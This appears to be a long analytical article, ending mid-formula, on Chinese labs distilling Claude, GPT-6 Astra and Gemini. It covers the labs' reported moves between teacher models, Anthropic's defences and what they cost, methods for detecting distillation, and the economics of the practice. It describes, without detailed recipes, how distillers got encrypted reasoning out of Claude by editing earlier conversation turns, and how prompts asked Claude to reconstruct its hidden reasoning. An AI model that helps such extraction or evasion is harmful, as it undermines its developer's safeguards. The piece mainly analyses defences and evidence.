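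In a long conversation, Claude needs its reasoning from earlier requests, so the API sends the customer an encrypted copy, called a thinking block. The customer's software returns the block with the next request, and the API decrypts it for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for API customers, distillers exploited this by editing the conversation before the block, which could get Claude to print the decrypted reasoning.

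The API now checks that nothing before the block has changed since Claude produced it. That includes the earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it.

In September this check had large gaps. By default it covered only accounts created on or after 31 August, where Anthropic saw the most distillation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer documentation, models older than Claude Fable 5.1, such as Opus 5, don't run the check at all. A lab with a stock of older accounts could therefore have continued distilling as before. Anthropic later applied the check to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

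Older Claude models can't read reasoning blocks from Fable 5.1, so a distiller can't take a saved block to a model with weaker safeguards. On several of the newest models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account, which hinders distillers who save encrypted transcripts and try to open them from a new account after a ban.

A distiller can still ask Claude to write out reasoning. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Claude can do that without any encrypted record, so Anthropic also uses two-stage classifiers. Such systems usually run a fast check on all traffic and pass anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one.

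Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for the requests it blocks, so distillers pay for failed attempts too. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation.

### What the 90 to 99% cut measures

In its post of 12 October, Anthropic wrote that these defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim from Anthropic, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had become 10 to 100 times lower. If only the reasoning tokens fell, labs could still collect Claude's ordinary answers, code and actions. Kopiczko and colleagues found that a student model can learn a lot from those.

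It matters whether the cut was closer to 90% or 99%. DeepSeek drew about 860,000 exchanges a day from Claude during the two weeks in July that Anthropic counted. If the cut applied to exchanges, and each exchange gave one training sample, DeepSeek would still get 86,000 samples a day after a 90% cut. It could collect 800,000, about the number it used to train its R1 students, in under ten days. After a 99% cut, collecting that many would take three months, about twice the time between Astra's release and V4.1-Flash 1017.

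The labs could also have moved to Astra because they preferred it, and taken less from Claude as a result. Anthropic published its estimate more than five weeks after Astra's release, so it could have seen a fall that its defences didn't cause. The share of attempts that succeed would measure the defences better than the amount taken.

Anthropic made the estimate for its own platform and called the evidence early. It can count only the extraction it detects, so a distiller who learned to avoid detection would make the defences look more effective. 杨 reports that Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons. But Anthropic acknowledged that the system had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to evade it. This is a significant limitation because a well-funded lab that loses access to a valuable teacher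 model has a strong reason to make such an attempt.

### How to test a distillation defence

Researchers at ETH Zurich have proposed a way to make such claims more precise. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a defence can be judged only against a stated attacker, whom they describe by three things:

- Q, the query budget: how many requests the attacker can send.
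- D, the data budget: how many different prompts the attacker has.
- P, the interface profile: what the attacker can send to the model and what comes back.

Anthropic's bans and charges reduce Q, and its summaries and checks on thinking blocks change P, but these defences do little about D. Good prompts are expensive to write, but Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers supply real ones every day, and Anthropic says both labs had already relayed such requests to Claude. A figure of 90 to 99% means little for a future campaign unless Anthropic also states the number of requests, the prompts and the kinds of access it assumes.

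Libon and colleagues showed how much the assumptions matter by testing antidistillation sampling, a defence that other researchers had proposed. It changes how the teacher picks each token w:

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(λ Δ(w))

Here p(w) is the teacher's usual probability for the token, Δ(w) is an estimate of how much the token would harm a student trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher generates text as usual. A higher λ makes the text less useful for training students but also makes the teacher's answers less accurate. In the settings the researchers studied, student accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%.

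The defence's inventors had tested it against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the unedited replies. Libon and colleagues used the same 5,231 school-level mathematics questions but deleted repetitive passages from the teacher's replies before training. This raised the student's accuracy significantly and required no extra requests or knowledge of the defence. They also varied the number of requests and whether the attacker could write the opening words of the teacher's reply. They concluded that changes this small could determine whether the defence was judged to work. Anthropic had already stopped letting customers write those opening words, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

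This experiment shows why a test against a passive attacker doesn't reliably predict what a determined lab could do. It used small models and a defence unlike Anthropic's main ones, so it doesn't show that Claude's protections are weak.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that researchers usually measure the student immediately after distillation. A capable lab would probably continue with reinforcement learning, and students trained with both methods perform best. A defence that leaves the student well behind at first might therefore make little difference to the finished model. OpenAI's experiment with an Astra-class teacher gave mixed results on this point.

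### What the defences cost

Honest developers also trigger the check on thinking blocks. Anthropic's documentation lists ordinary causes, such as updating the date in the system prompt, shortening old tool results or adding a tool halfway through a session. The errors can be hard to find because a developer whose account predates 31 August may see none, while customers running the same software with newer accounts do. Dropping the affected blocks keeps the software running, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

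Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, but even a low rate can affect agents because they send many requests. If the classifiers wrongly blocked 0.1% of requests, independently of one another, an agent that sent 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. The actual rate may be much lower, and an agent can often try again, but Anthropic now charges for the blocked request as well.

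Customers who have nothing to do with distillation also lose a record of why an agent acted as it did. patrick warned developers not to promise anyone an audit trail based on Claude's summaries. O'Shei made the same objection to OpenAI's restrictions, arguing that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an agent is going wrong. He acknowledged that written reasoning is not always reliable, but thought it often gave the earliest warning.

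Enforcement costs Anthropic money too. According to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), the company disclosed in its prospectus that about 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Anthropic had already earned this money, so it loses only these customers' future business when it bans them. The figure covers every kind of violation, and the share from distillers could be small.

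The ban totals are equally broad. 袁 reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals, and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. One user in China expected to be banned for being there, but was banned because Anthropic's system judged the user to be under 18. The article also describes a market in Claude accounts, where a lab could try to buy accounts old enough to escape the new check.

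### Was Astra the better teacher?

By the time the two Chinese models came out, Astra was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the October Intelligence Index and five points behind Claude Opus 5.5. A lab that wanted the highest-scoring teacher model in late October would have chosen Claude.

But DeepSeek and Moonshot had to choose which models to train on earlier, and Anthropic says the Chinese campaigns it tracked had mostly targeted its Opus-class models. Kimi K3 was already about as good as Opus 4.8 in July, so Moonshot would have gained little from further training on Opus 4.8's answers. Astra, which scored nine points above K3 on the October index, was significantly better than the older Opus models, and it may have had strengths that Claude lacked.

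The labs may have turned to Astra simply because it was new, as MiniMax had turned to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Astra was not easier to buy than Claude, at least at first, but the proxy services that provide access to Claude can also offer OpenAI's models. A lab that already used such a service could switch to Astra without setting up a new way to get access.

List prices probably mattered less than how often an attempt to extract reasoning succeeded:

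cost per usable trace = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If Anthropic's defences cut a lab's success rate from 50% to 5%, the lab had to pay for an average of 20 attempts per Claude trace instead of two. Each trace became ten times as expensive, even before any loss from banned accounts. Prices rarely differ that much between frontier models, and stolen payment cards and API keys make the official price matter even less.

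On this measure, Astra was probably attractive in September. In OpenAI's own test, attackers extracted reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time under the launch safeguards. Anthropic has published no comparable success rate, so the comparison with Claude is rough. Most plausibly, the labs would have tried Astra anyway because it was new and strong, and Claude's defences made them rely on Astra more heavily.

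### The reported move to Gemini

In late November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had changed targets again. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the lab's work and that the latest models from Google and Meta had become attractive substitutes. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

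About a week later, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese AI firms were turning to Google's latest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), which labels the story a rumour, identifies the models as Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon.

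*Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) says that The Information did not name the firms. Reuters had named Moonshot, but neither outlet linked DeepSeek to the move to Gemini. The two reports support each other somewhat, though both rely on anonymous sources and may share some of them.

Google had not commented publicly when Faisal wrote. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, had reportedly noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for the Gemini 4 models, with requests that closely resembled distillation by Chinese companies. Two people familiar with its internal discussions said it was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has not published counts or described its methods.

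The sources for this move attribute it directly to the defences, which makes the first explanation stronger here than it was for Astra. But Gemini had also become a better model to train on, so Chinese labs would have had good reason to try it even if OpenAI and Anthropic had changed nothing. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October, when Google offered it only to selected users. Google released Neon on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis found that it matched Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

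OpenAI also tightened its defences late in this sequence. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and published its figures on the new safeguards three days later, and Reuters had reported Moonshot's move by 26 November. If the defences caused the move, the labs either reacted within weeks or were responding to earlier measures such as bans.

### Did distillation move or shrink?

Each company can measure distillation only on its own platform, so it may see a large fall even when the overall fall is small. Suppose a lab collects 100,000 reasoning traces a month from Claude. New defences then cut that to 5,000, and the lab starts collecting 60,000 a month from Astra. Anthropic would correctly report a 95% cut, but the lab's total would have fallen by only 35%. If the lab also collected 35,000 a month from Gemini, its total would return to 100,000.

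The reported move from Claude to Astra and then to Gemini fits this kind of displacement. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. The review is evidence of continuing demand across many organisations, but it doesn't measure how much output they obtained.

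There is also some evidence that the defences reduced distillation overall, rather than only shifting it to other models. Moonshot's work reportedly slowed even though it had substitutes. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and one of Reuters' sources said that tougher safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. If labs could switch teacher models without difficulty, the defences would not have delayed them.

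But the delays may have another cause. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese AI firms with more than a set amount of computing power. Constantin reports that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad. The rule took effect too late in November to explain all of Zhipu's missed target, but it makes any later delay a poor measure of how well the distillation defences worked.

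The defences have probably moved some of the distillation to other companies and made all of it slower and more expensive. How much further they reduce it depends on the least protected frontier model. A lab that can still distill Gemini loses only part of what it gained from Claude and Astra, so Google's next measures could matter more than another improvement at Anthropic. If Google's defences prove as effective as Anthropic says its own are, distillers will have to turn to Meta, weaker models or transcripts from resellers.

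## How strong is the evidence that the two models were trained on Astra?

DeepSeek and Moonshot probably trained their October models on some of Astra's outputs, and the case is stronger for Moonshot. The evidence that they relied heavily on Astra is much weaker. It comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet, and nobody outside the companies seems to have published a test of either model that could confirm or refute that claim.

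### What the sources could know

The Information's phrase "direct knowledge" doesn't specify how much its sources could know. Someone who worked on a lab's training data could say what share of it came from Astra, but a reseller of Astra accounts would know only that the lab had bought access.

The phrase also covers two companies. If The Information had two sources and each knew about only one lab, the claim about each lab would depend on one person. "Heavily" is vague without a number. One engineer might use the word when a tenth of the fine-tuning data came from Astra, and another only when most of it did.

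No second outlet appears to have confirmed the October report with its own sources. The closest thing to independent support is the late-November Reuters story about safeguards slowing Moonshot's work. It suggests that Moonshot was distilling, since the safeguards would hardly slow a lab that wasn't. But the Reuters story doesn't show that K3.1 Pro learned from Astra, and it doesn't mention DeepSeek's model.

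### What fits into seven weeks

Astra had been on sale for 44 days when DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash 1017, and for 50 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Collecting enough of Astra's replies to train on would have taken only a small part of that time. natolambert's *How distillation is used today* reports that labs' supervised fine-tuning sets have reached around a million prompts, and that good prompts are often the hardest part to get. DeepSeek and Moonshot already had prompts from their own customers.

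The table gives rough times for each step. The collection times assume that the labs could query Astra as fast as Anthropic says they queried Claude in the summer. The training times assume a computing cluster that needs 60 days to pretrain V4.1-Flash.

| Step | Amount | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect single replies | 1 million | 1 to 2 days | 4 days |
| Record agent sessions of 50 exchanges each | 100,000 | 6 days | 20 days |
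| Fine-tune, three passes through the replies | 8 billion tokens per pass | under an hour | not estimated |
| Pretrain from scratch | 45 trillion tokens | 60 days | not estimated |

The fine-tuning figure follows from the number of tokens. A million replies of 8,000 tokens each contain 8 billion tokens, and DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on about 5,600 times as many. One pass through the replies would therefore take about 15 minutes on the cluster used for pretraining. Training on long replies is less efficient, but even at a tenth of the speed, three passes would take less than a day.

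Most of the seven weeks would go to the work after fine-tuning, which natolambert calls "the start of a long, strenuous process" that includes generating and filtering more data. Reinforcement learning and testing also take time. Seven weeks is tight for a lab that has to develop this process, but DeepSeek and Moonshot already had one running.

Neither lab had the time or the need to pretrain a large new model on Astra's outputs. Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro on K3, and DeepSeek had released the first V4.1-Flash only a week after Astra. If the October models were trained on Astra's outputs, it must have happened during post-training.

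The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have relied on Astra. Astra went on sale about halfway between the launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot began its large reinforcement learning effort soon after K3, it did much of that work before Astra was available. Astra could still have contributed a lot in the last few weeks, especially if Moonshot used it to write practice tasks or grade answers.

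The timing shows that the claim is possible but makes it only slightly more likely. DeepSeek had produced an even larger jump with its update to V4 Flash on 31 July, five weeks before Astra's release.

佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, cites a Moonshot representative who said that the leap made by K3, the earlier model, came mainly from original architecture and not from distilling existing models. A new architecture can't explain most of the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. 佘 also argued that K3.1 Pro disproved the idea that Chinese labs depend on distillation, because Moonshot had improved its model while Anthropic's new defences were in force. Two days later, The Information reported that the labs had used OpenAI's model.

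### What the labs' history adds

If Anthropic's attributions are right, both labs had the accounts, software and willingness to collect a rival's outputs on a large scale. OpenAI also linked the core of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot. It would be surprising if the labs had ignored a strong new model from OpenAI.

The October claim also requires that the labs trained these two models on the outputs they collected, and that those outputs made up a large part of the training. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's history made it 90% likely to have collected Astra's outputs. Suppose also that, if it had, it was 80% likely to have trained the October model on them, and that, if it did, it was 40% likely to have relied on them heavily. Before counting what The Information's sources said, the chance of any training on Astra would be 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and the chance of heavy reliance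 would be about 29% (0.72 × 0.4).

The testimony should raise both figures, but perhaps by less than it seems. A source at OpenAI who saw a surge of suspicious requests to Astra might have suspected Moonshot because of the July campaign. Treating the campaign and the testimony as separate evidence would then count some of the same information twice.

### What a model calls itself

Many people suspected that Moonshot had distilled Claude because K3 sometimes said it was Claude. Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim asked seven Chinese and Western models about their identity. According to RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026), K3 claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 attempts when nothing in the prompt suggested it. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. K3 stopped making the claim from 20 July, which suggests that Moonshot changed something on its servers.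 The researchers said their results did not prove distillation from any particular model.

A commenter on the post *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* doubted that copying alone explained the behaviour, because a lab could replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data. The objection is reasonable, but removing the name may not be enough. In *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, dropped every answer that mentioned a model or a lab, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. The fine-tuned models often began to identify as GPT or Claude.

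A related experiment shows that a model's style and its claimed identity can come from different models. In *models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, teacher models wrote answers in imitation of other models, and student models were trained on those answers. The students picked up the imitated model's style but on average leaned towards the identity of the model that wrote the text. A student trained on Claude's imitations of Gemini could therefore sound more like Gemini and still call itself Claude.

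These experiments make it more informative than it first appears when a model calls itself by another model's name, but this is still weak evidence. Zhong notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes says it is DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Hardly anyone takes this as proof that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek, since Chinese web pages contain many conversations in which a model gives that name. If K3.1 Pro called itself ChatGPT, that would be even less useful, because ChatGPT is the best-known name for an AI system and the name wouldn't distinguish Astra from OpenAI's older models.

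### Shared phrasing and similar results

Similar wording is also weak evidence of which model another model was trained on. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, each on the outputs of one of five teacher models, then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Measures of text similarity scored about 0.52 on average, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

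The researchers had more success with grammar. They reduced the text to sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and preposition, and looked for those each teacher favoured. This identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven sets of tasks, compared with 20% by chance. The patterns are a real signal, but they would be a weak basis for an accusation, especially as the true teacher was always among the five candidates. The researchers also warned that further fine-tuning, training on several teachers, or using teachers that had learned from the same data could obscure the patterns.

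Frontier models also resemble each other. One commenter on Berczi and Kim's post reported that, when asked to write obscure programs, Claude and OpenAI's models tended toward the same visuals and descriptions, and both tended to use "verdant" for something green. A phrase like that in K3.1 Pro's output couldn't show which of them it was trained on, if either.

Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence of which model was the teacher. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro gained 54 points over K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in independent tests, but only two on CritPt, a physics test. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro beat Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored 30 points lower than Astra on a scientific version of it. That combination would be less likely if Moonshot had mostly trained K3.1 Pro to imitate Astra. Reinforcement learning on practice tasks would explain the results at least as well, though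 Astra could have written some of those tasks.

### A test that compares two versions of a model

A more promising approach is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a test that asks how much better the new version has become at predicting each possible teacher's text. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the study. The test has five steps:

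1. Choose the student model and an earlier version of it, called the reference.
2. Give a set of public questions to each candidate teacher and save the answers.
3. Measure how improbable each answer is according to the student and according to the reference. This is the same loss, averaged per token, that labs use in supervised fine-tuning.
4. Subtract the student's loss from the reference's, and average the result for each teacher.
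5. Compare the top teacher's score with the runner-up's, and make an accusation only if the gap is large enough.

The score for one answer y from teacher k to question x is:

score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

Here ℓ_R is the reference's loss and ℓ_S is the student's. A high score means the student has become much better at predicting this teacher's writing. The following numbers are invented to show why the subtraction matters.

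| Candidate teacher | Loss under the reference | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A is the most likely teacher because the student has improved most on A's text since its earlier version. The gap between A and the runner-up is 0.22. The student predicts teacher B's text best, but the earlier version already predicted that text well. A test that didn't use the earlier version as a reference would choose B.

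The researchers then check whether the gap exceeds a threshold by more than chance would explain. They do this with two separate sets of questions, and both must point to the same teacher.

When the true teacher was among the candidates, the test correctly identified it for all 19 small students that the researchers had trained themselves, with four candidates each. It did the same for all seven existing models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1, with ten candidates. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

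The test was less reliable at deciding whether any of the candidates had taught the student. To measure this, the researchers ran it once with the true teacher on the list and once without it, when the correct result was to identify no one. The last column of the table shows how often the test wrongly identified one of the remaining candidates in the second run.

| Case | Correct yes-or-no results | False accusations |
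|---|---|---|
| New student, familiar teacher | 63 of 76 (82.9%) | 0 of 19 |
| New teacher | 46 of 76 (60.5%) | 5 of 19 |
| Existing students of R1 | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 0 of 7 |

A teacher is familiar if the researchers had used its other students to set the threshold. Astra would be a new teacher for an outsider, so the second row is the most relevant. In that row, the test detected the true teacher for 13 of the 19 students when that teacher was on the list, and flagged a wrong one for 5 of the 19 when it wasn't. A positive result would multiply the odds that a model was trained on Astra by only about 13 ÷ 5, or 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to about 72%.

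False accusations are a particular risk here because Moonshot may have collected reasoning from OpenAI's older models in July. If an outsider tested K3.1 Pro against a list of possible teacher models that included Astra but not the GPT-5.6 models, the test might wrongly attribute the GPT-5.6 models' influence to Astra.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem, because outsiders don't have Astra's full reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues gave the test only R1's final answers, without the traces that the students had learned from, it didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven students. If DeepSeek or Moonshot extracted Astra's traces and trained on them, an outside test could easily miss it.

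If the labs used only Astra's visible answers, the test would have a better chance of detecting it, but still not a good one. One of the teacher models in the study, Meta's Llama 3.3, doesn't write a separate reasoning trace. The test ranked Llama as the most likely teacher for all seven models trained on its answers, but its lead was large enough to support an accusation in only one case.

The researchers also studied simpler training than the labs probably used. Their student models learned from one teacher through supervised fine-tuning as the last stage of training. Moonshot followed any such stage with a large amount of reinforcement learning, and either lab may have had a second model rewrite Astra's answers. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know which model their test would identify after a rewrite.

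Another method, proposed by Shi, Zheng and colleagues in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), requires only the student's weights. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's text and can later look for in another model's, would be more decisive. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged about 80% of the texts from a student fine-tuned on a watermarked teacher's text, compared with under 1.5% for students of an unmarked teacher. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), the stated false-alarm rates for a related method matched the rates in tests on clean models. OpenAI could use this approach only if it had watermarked Astra's text before the labs collected it.

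### The web is full of AI-written text

A lab's model can pick up another model's habits without the lab sending that model a request. People post chatbot answers on forums, publish AI-written articles and share collections of conversations, and developers gather this text when they collect web pages for pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledged that this had happened with the base model of R1. Chatbot text in the pretraining data is a good explanation for general traces of OpenAI's models, and perhaps for some of K3's confusion with Claude.

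Accidental exposure is a weaker explanation for traces of Astra in particular. The labs pretrained their base models before Astra's release, so the pretraining data would have contained almost none of its text. Some might have entered by accident during post-training, for example through public code that Astra had written, but seven weeks is a short time for much of it to spread.

Comparing a model with its earlier version also removes much of the effect of AI-written web pages. K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same pretraining, so these pages should affect both, and the subtraction in the test cancels most of their influence. A good reference model therefore matters more than a long list of candidates.

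Without one, the method can give doubtful results. Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B using GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, as the reference. The most likely teachers appeared to be DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI had trained its model on the output of its Chinese competitors' models. The researchers thought OpenAI's o1 might instead have influenced all three models, and called the result highly uncertain.

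They had a similar difficulty with R1. Their test ranked o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of its possible teachers. They also looked for o1's habit of using unusual characters, and R1 showed a gap of 0.94, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for models they had deliberately trained on o1. This is some evidence against DeepSeek's statement that R1 did not learn from OpenAI's reasoning. But the reference was an old and much smaller DeepSeek model, and a gap more than ten times the expected size suggests that something other than distillation contributed to it.

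### What would settle the matter

OpenAI's account logs could show whether people linked to the two labs sent Astra large numbers of requests between 3 September and the October releases. They would also show Astra's replies. Like Anthropic's counts for Claude, the logs alone would prove that replies were collected, but not that either lab trained a model on them.

The companies' training data would be the most direct evidence, and the only kind that could show what share of it came from Astra. Neither company has published its post-training data. They could let an independent auditor examine it instead, but the auditor would need some way to check that nothing was missing.

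A researcher with enough hardware could run a controlled comparison without the labs' cooperation, because the weights of both October models are public. K3 and the first V4.1-Flash would make unusually good references. The researcher could apply Rawat and colleagues' test to both pairs, with Astra, GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini as candidate teachers. Running the test on other updated models that had no access to Astra would show how often it gives false positives.

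OpenAI could run a much stronger version of this test. It has Astra's full reasoning traces and has already trained student models on an Astra-class model, and it could use those students to set the threshold. It could also compare replies it sent to suspicious accounts with replies to similar questions that it kept internal. If K3.1 Pro predicted the first group better than K3 did, but not the second, the improvement would be hard to explain unless K3.1 Pro had been trained on the replies in the first group.

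A negative result would be less conclusive. If the labs used Astra only to grade answers or write practice tasks, the two models might never have trained on its replies, and a test based on Astra's writing could miss that it was used.

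## How much does distillation save, and how much of the labs' progress does it explain?

At list prices, enough of Astra's replies to train on would cost between tens of thousands and tens of millions of dollars. This is little compared with leading labs' research spending, though a large campaign could cost more than DeepSeek's final pretraining run. Distillation mainly saves a lab the expense of making training data and running some experiments. It probably accounts for part of the Chinese labs' progress, but nobody has measured how much.

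### What Astra's replies would cost

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for developers, the model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The cost of a campaign is then:

cost = exchanges × (input tokens × $10 + output tokens × $50) ÷ 1,000,000

The number of exchanges with Astra is unknown, so the table uses the numbers Anthropic reported for Claude. It assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, based on an estimate by Interconnects. If a fifth of those tokens are input, each exchange costs between $0.42 and $1.05.

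| Campaign of the same size as | Exchanges | Short exchanges | Long exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's, February count | 150,000 | $63,000 | $158,000 |
| DeepSeek's, September count | 12.1 million | $5.1 million | $12.7 million |
| Moonshot's, September count | 23 million | $9.7 million | $24.2 million |

OpenAI charges half as much for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, which would suit a lab collecting single replies. But customers pay for Astra's hidden reasoning as well as the text they receive, so a lab might pay for 8,000 output tokens and get 2,000. Stolen cards and keys would lower the true cost, and banned accounts would raise it.

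Agent sessions are much cheaper per exchange. Each step mostly resends the text from the previous step, for which OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price, and the model often writes only a short command. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* gives Astra's average cost per test task as $0.82 to $3.26, depending on its reasoning setting. If 23 million exchanges made up 460,000 sessions about the size of these tasks, they would cost only $0.4 million to $1.5 million.

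OpenAI's usage limits wouldn't delay a lab for long. A customer in the highest tier on the price page can use 40 million tokens a minute, enough to collect 12.1 million short exchanges in about two days. Labs that spread their requests over thousands of accounts are therefore more likely trying to avoid detection than to collect data faster.

### Compared with training a model

DeepSeek put the final training of V3, the base model behind R1, at about $5.6 million and R1's own post-training at $294,000. Both figures cover only the rental value of the chips. Training cost rises roughly with the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4.1-Flash has at most 16 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its pretraining would have cost about $7 million at the same price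 and efficiency.

By that estimate, 23 million single replies from Astra would cost more than pretraining V4.1-Flash once. American models have cost far more to train. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and today's models probably cost much more.

The final training run is also a small part of what a lab spends. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used about $5 billion worth of computing for research in 2024, mostly for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that MiniMax and Zhipu also used much more computing power for experiments than for final runs. Anthropic says distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. That is believable if the cost includes research, but much less so if it includes only the computing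 for one finished model.

### What a lab saves, and what it still has to pay for

Distillation's clearest saving is on the specialists whom developers pay to solve problems in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields and write down their reasoning. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says Western labs spend billions of dollars on this work through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' outputs, and describes those outputs as vastly cheaper than human work while keeping much of the quality.

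Some Chinese labs may have few good domestic alternatives to distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that one research team said it had tried Chinese data vendors and found their work poor. Beren, however, thinks China has enough experts to build a data industry quickly if its labs needed one.

A teacher can also write practice tasks and grade attempts at them, which saves the lab some design work. The teacher's answers show what a successful approach looks like, so the lab can skip some experiments that would have failed. It is hard to estimate how much this saves because nobody knows how many experiments the lab would have needed.

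The lab still has to pretrain a strong student and run most of the reinforcement learning itself. Interconnects points out that generating the student's own attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and a teacher's attempts can't replace them. The lab also needs practice environments in which the model can't get a reward by cheating, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. Working out which teacher's replies help the student takes research too.

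Distillation also partly replaces a lab's own chips, because OpenAI's chips produce Astra's replies. Interconnects argues that this is valuable to Chinese labs because they can get money more easily than chips, and buying access through a reseller is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Both have a point, because a lab that collects replies from Astra still needs its own chips to train a large student model on them.

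### Several times less computing power

Epoch AI tried to estimate the overall saving, starting with the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. An ordinary model would have needed several times as much pretraining to match their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and at least a hundred times as much to match them on MATH, a set of competition problems. The general benefit is probably smaller, since reasoning traces are particularly helpful for mathematics.

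Epoch AI then looked for examples across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. In head-to-head votes, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini did worse on tests of knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could reduce the computing power a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

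Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a lab has a tenth of its rival's computing power and distillation makes it three times as efficient, it can train as if it had three tenths of its rival's computing power. That is a large advantage, but the lab would still need good methods of its own to stay close.

A saving in computing power can also be converted into time, if we assume how quickly the leading labs improve:

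extra lag in months = 12 × log(saving) ÷ log(yearly growth)

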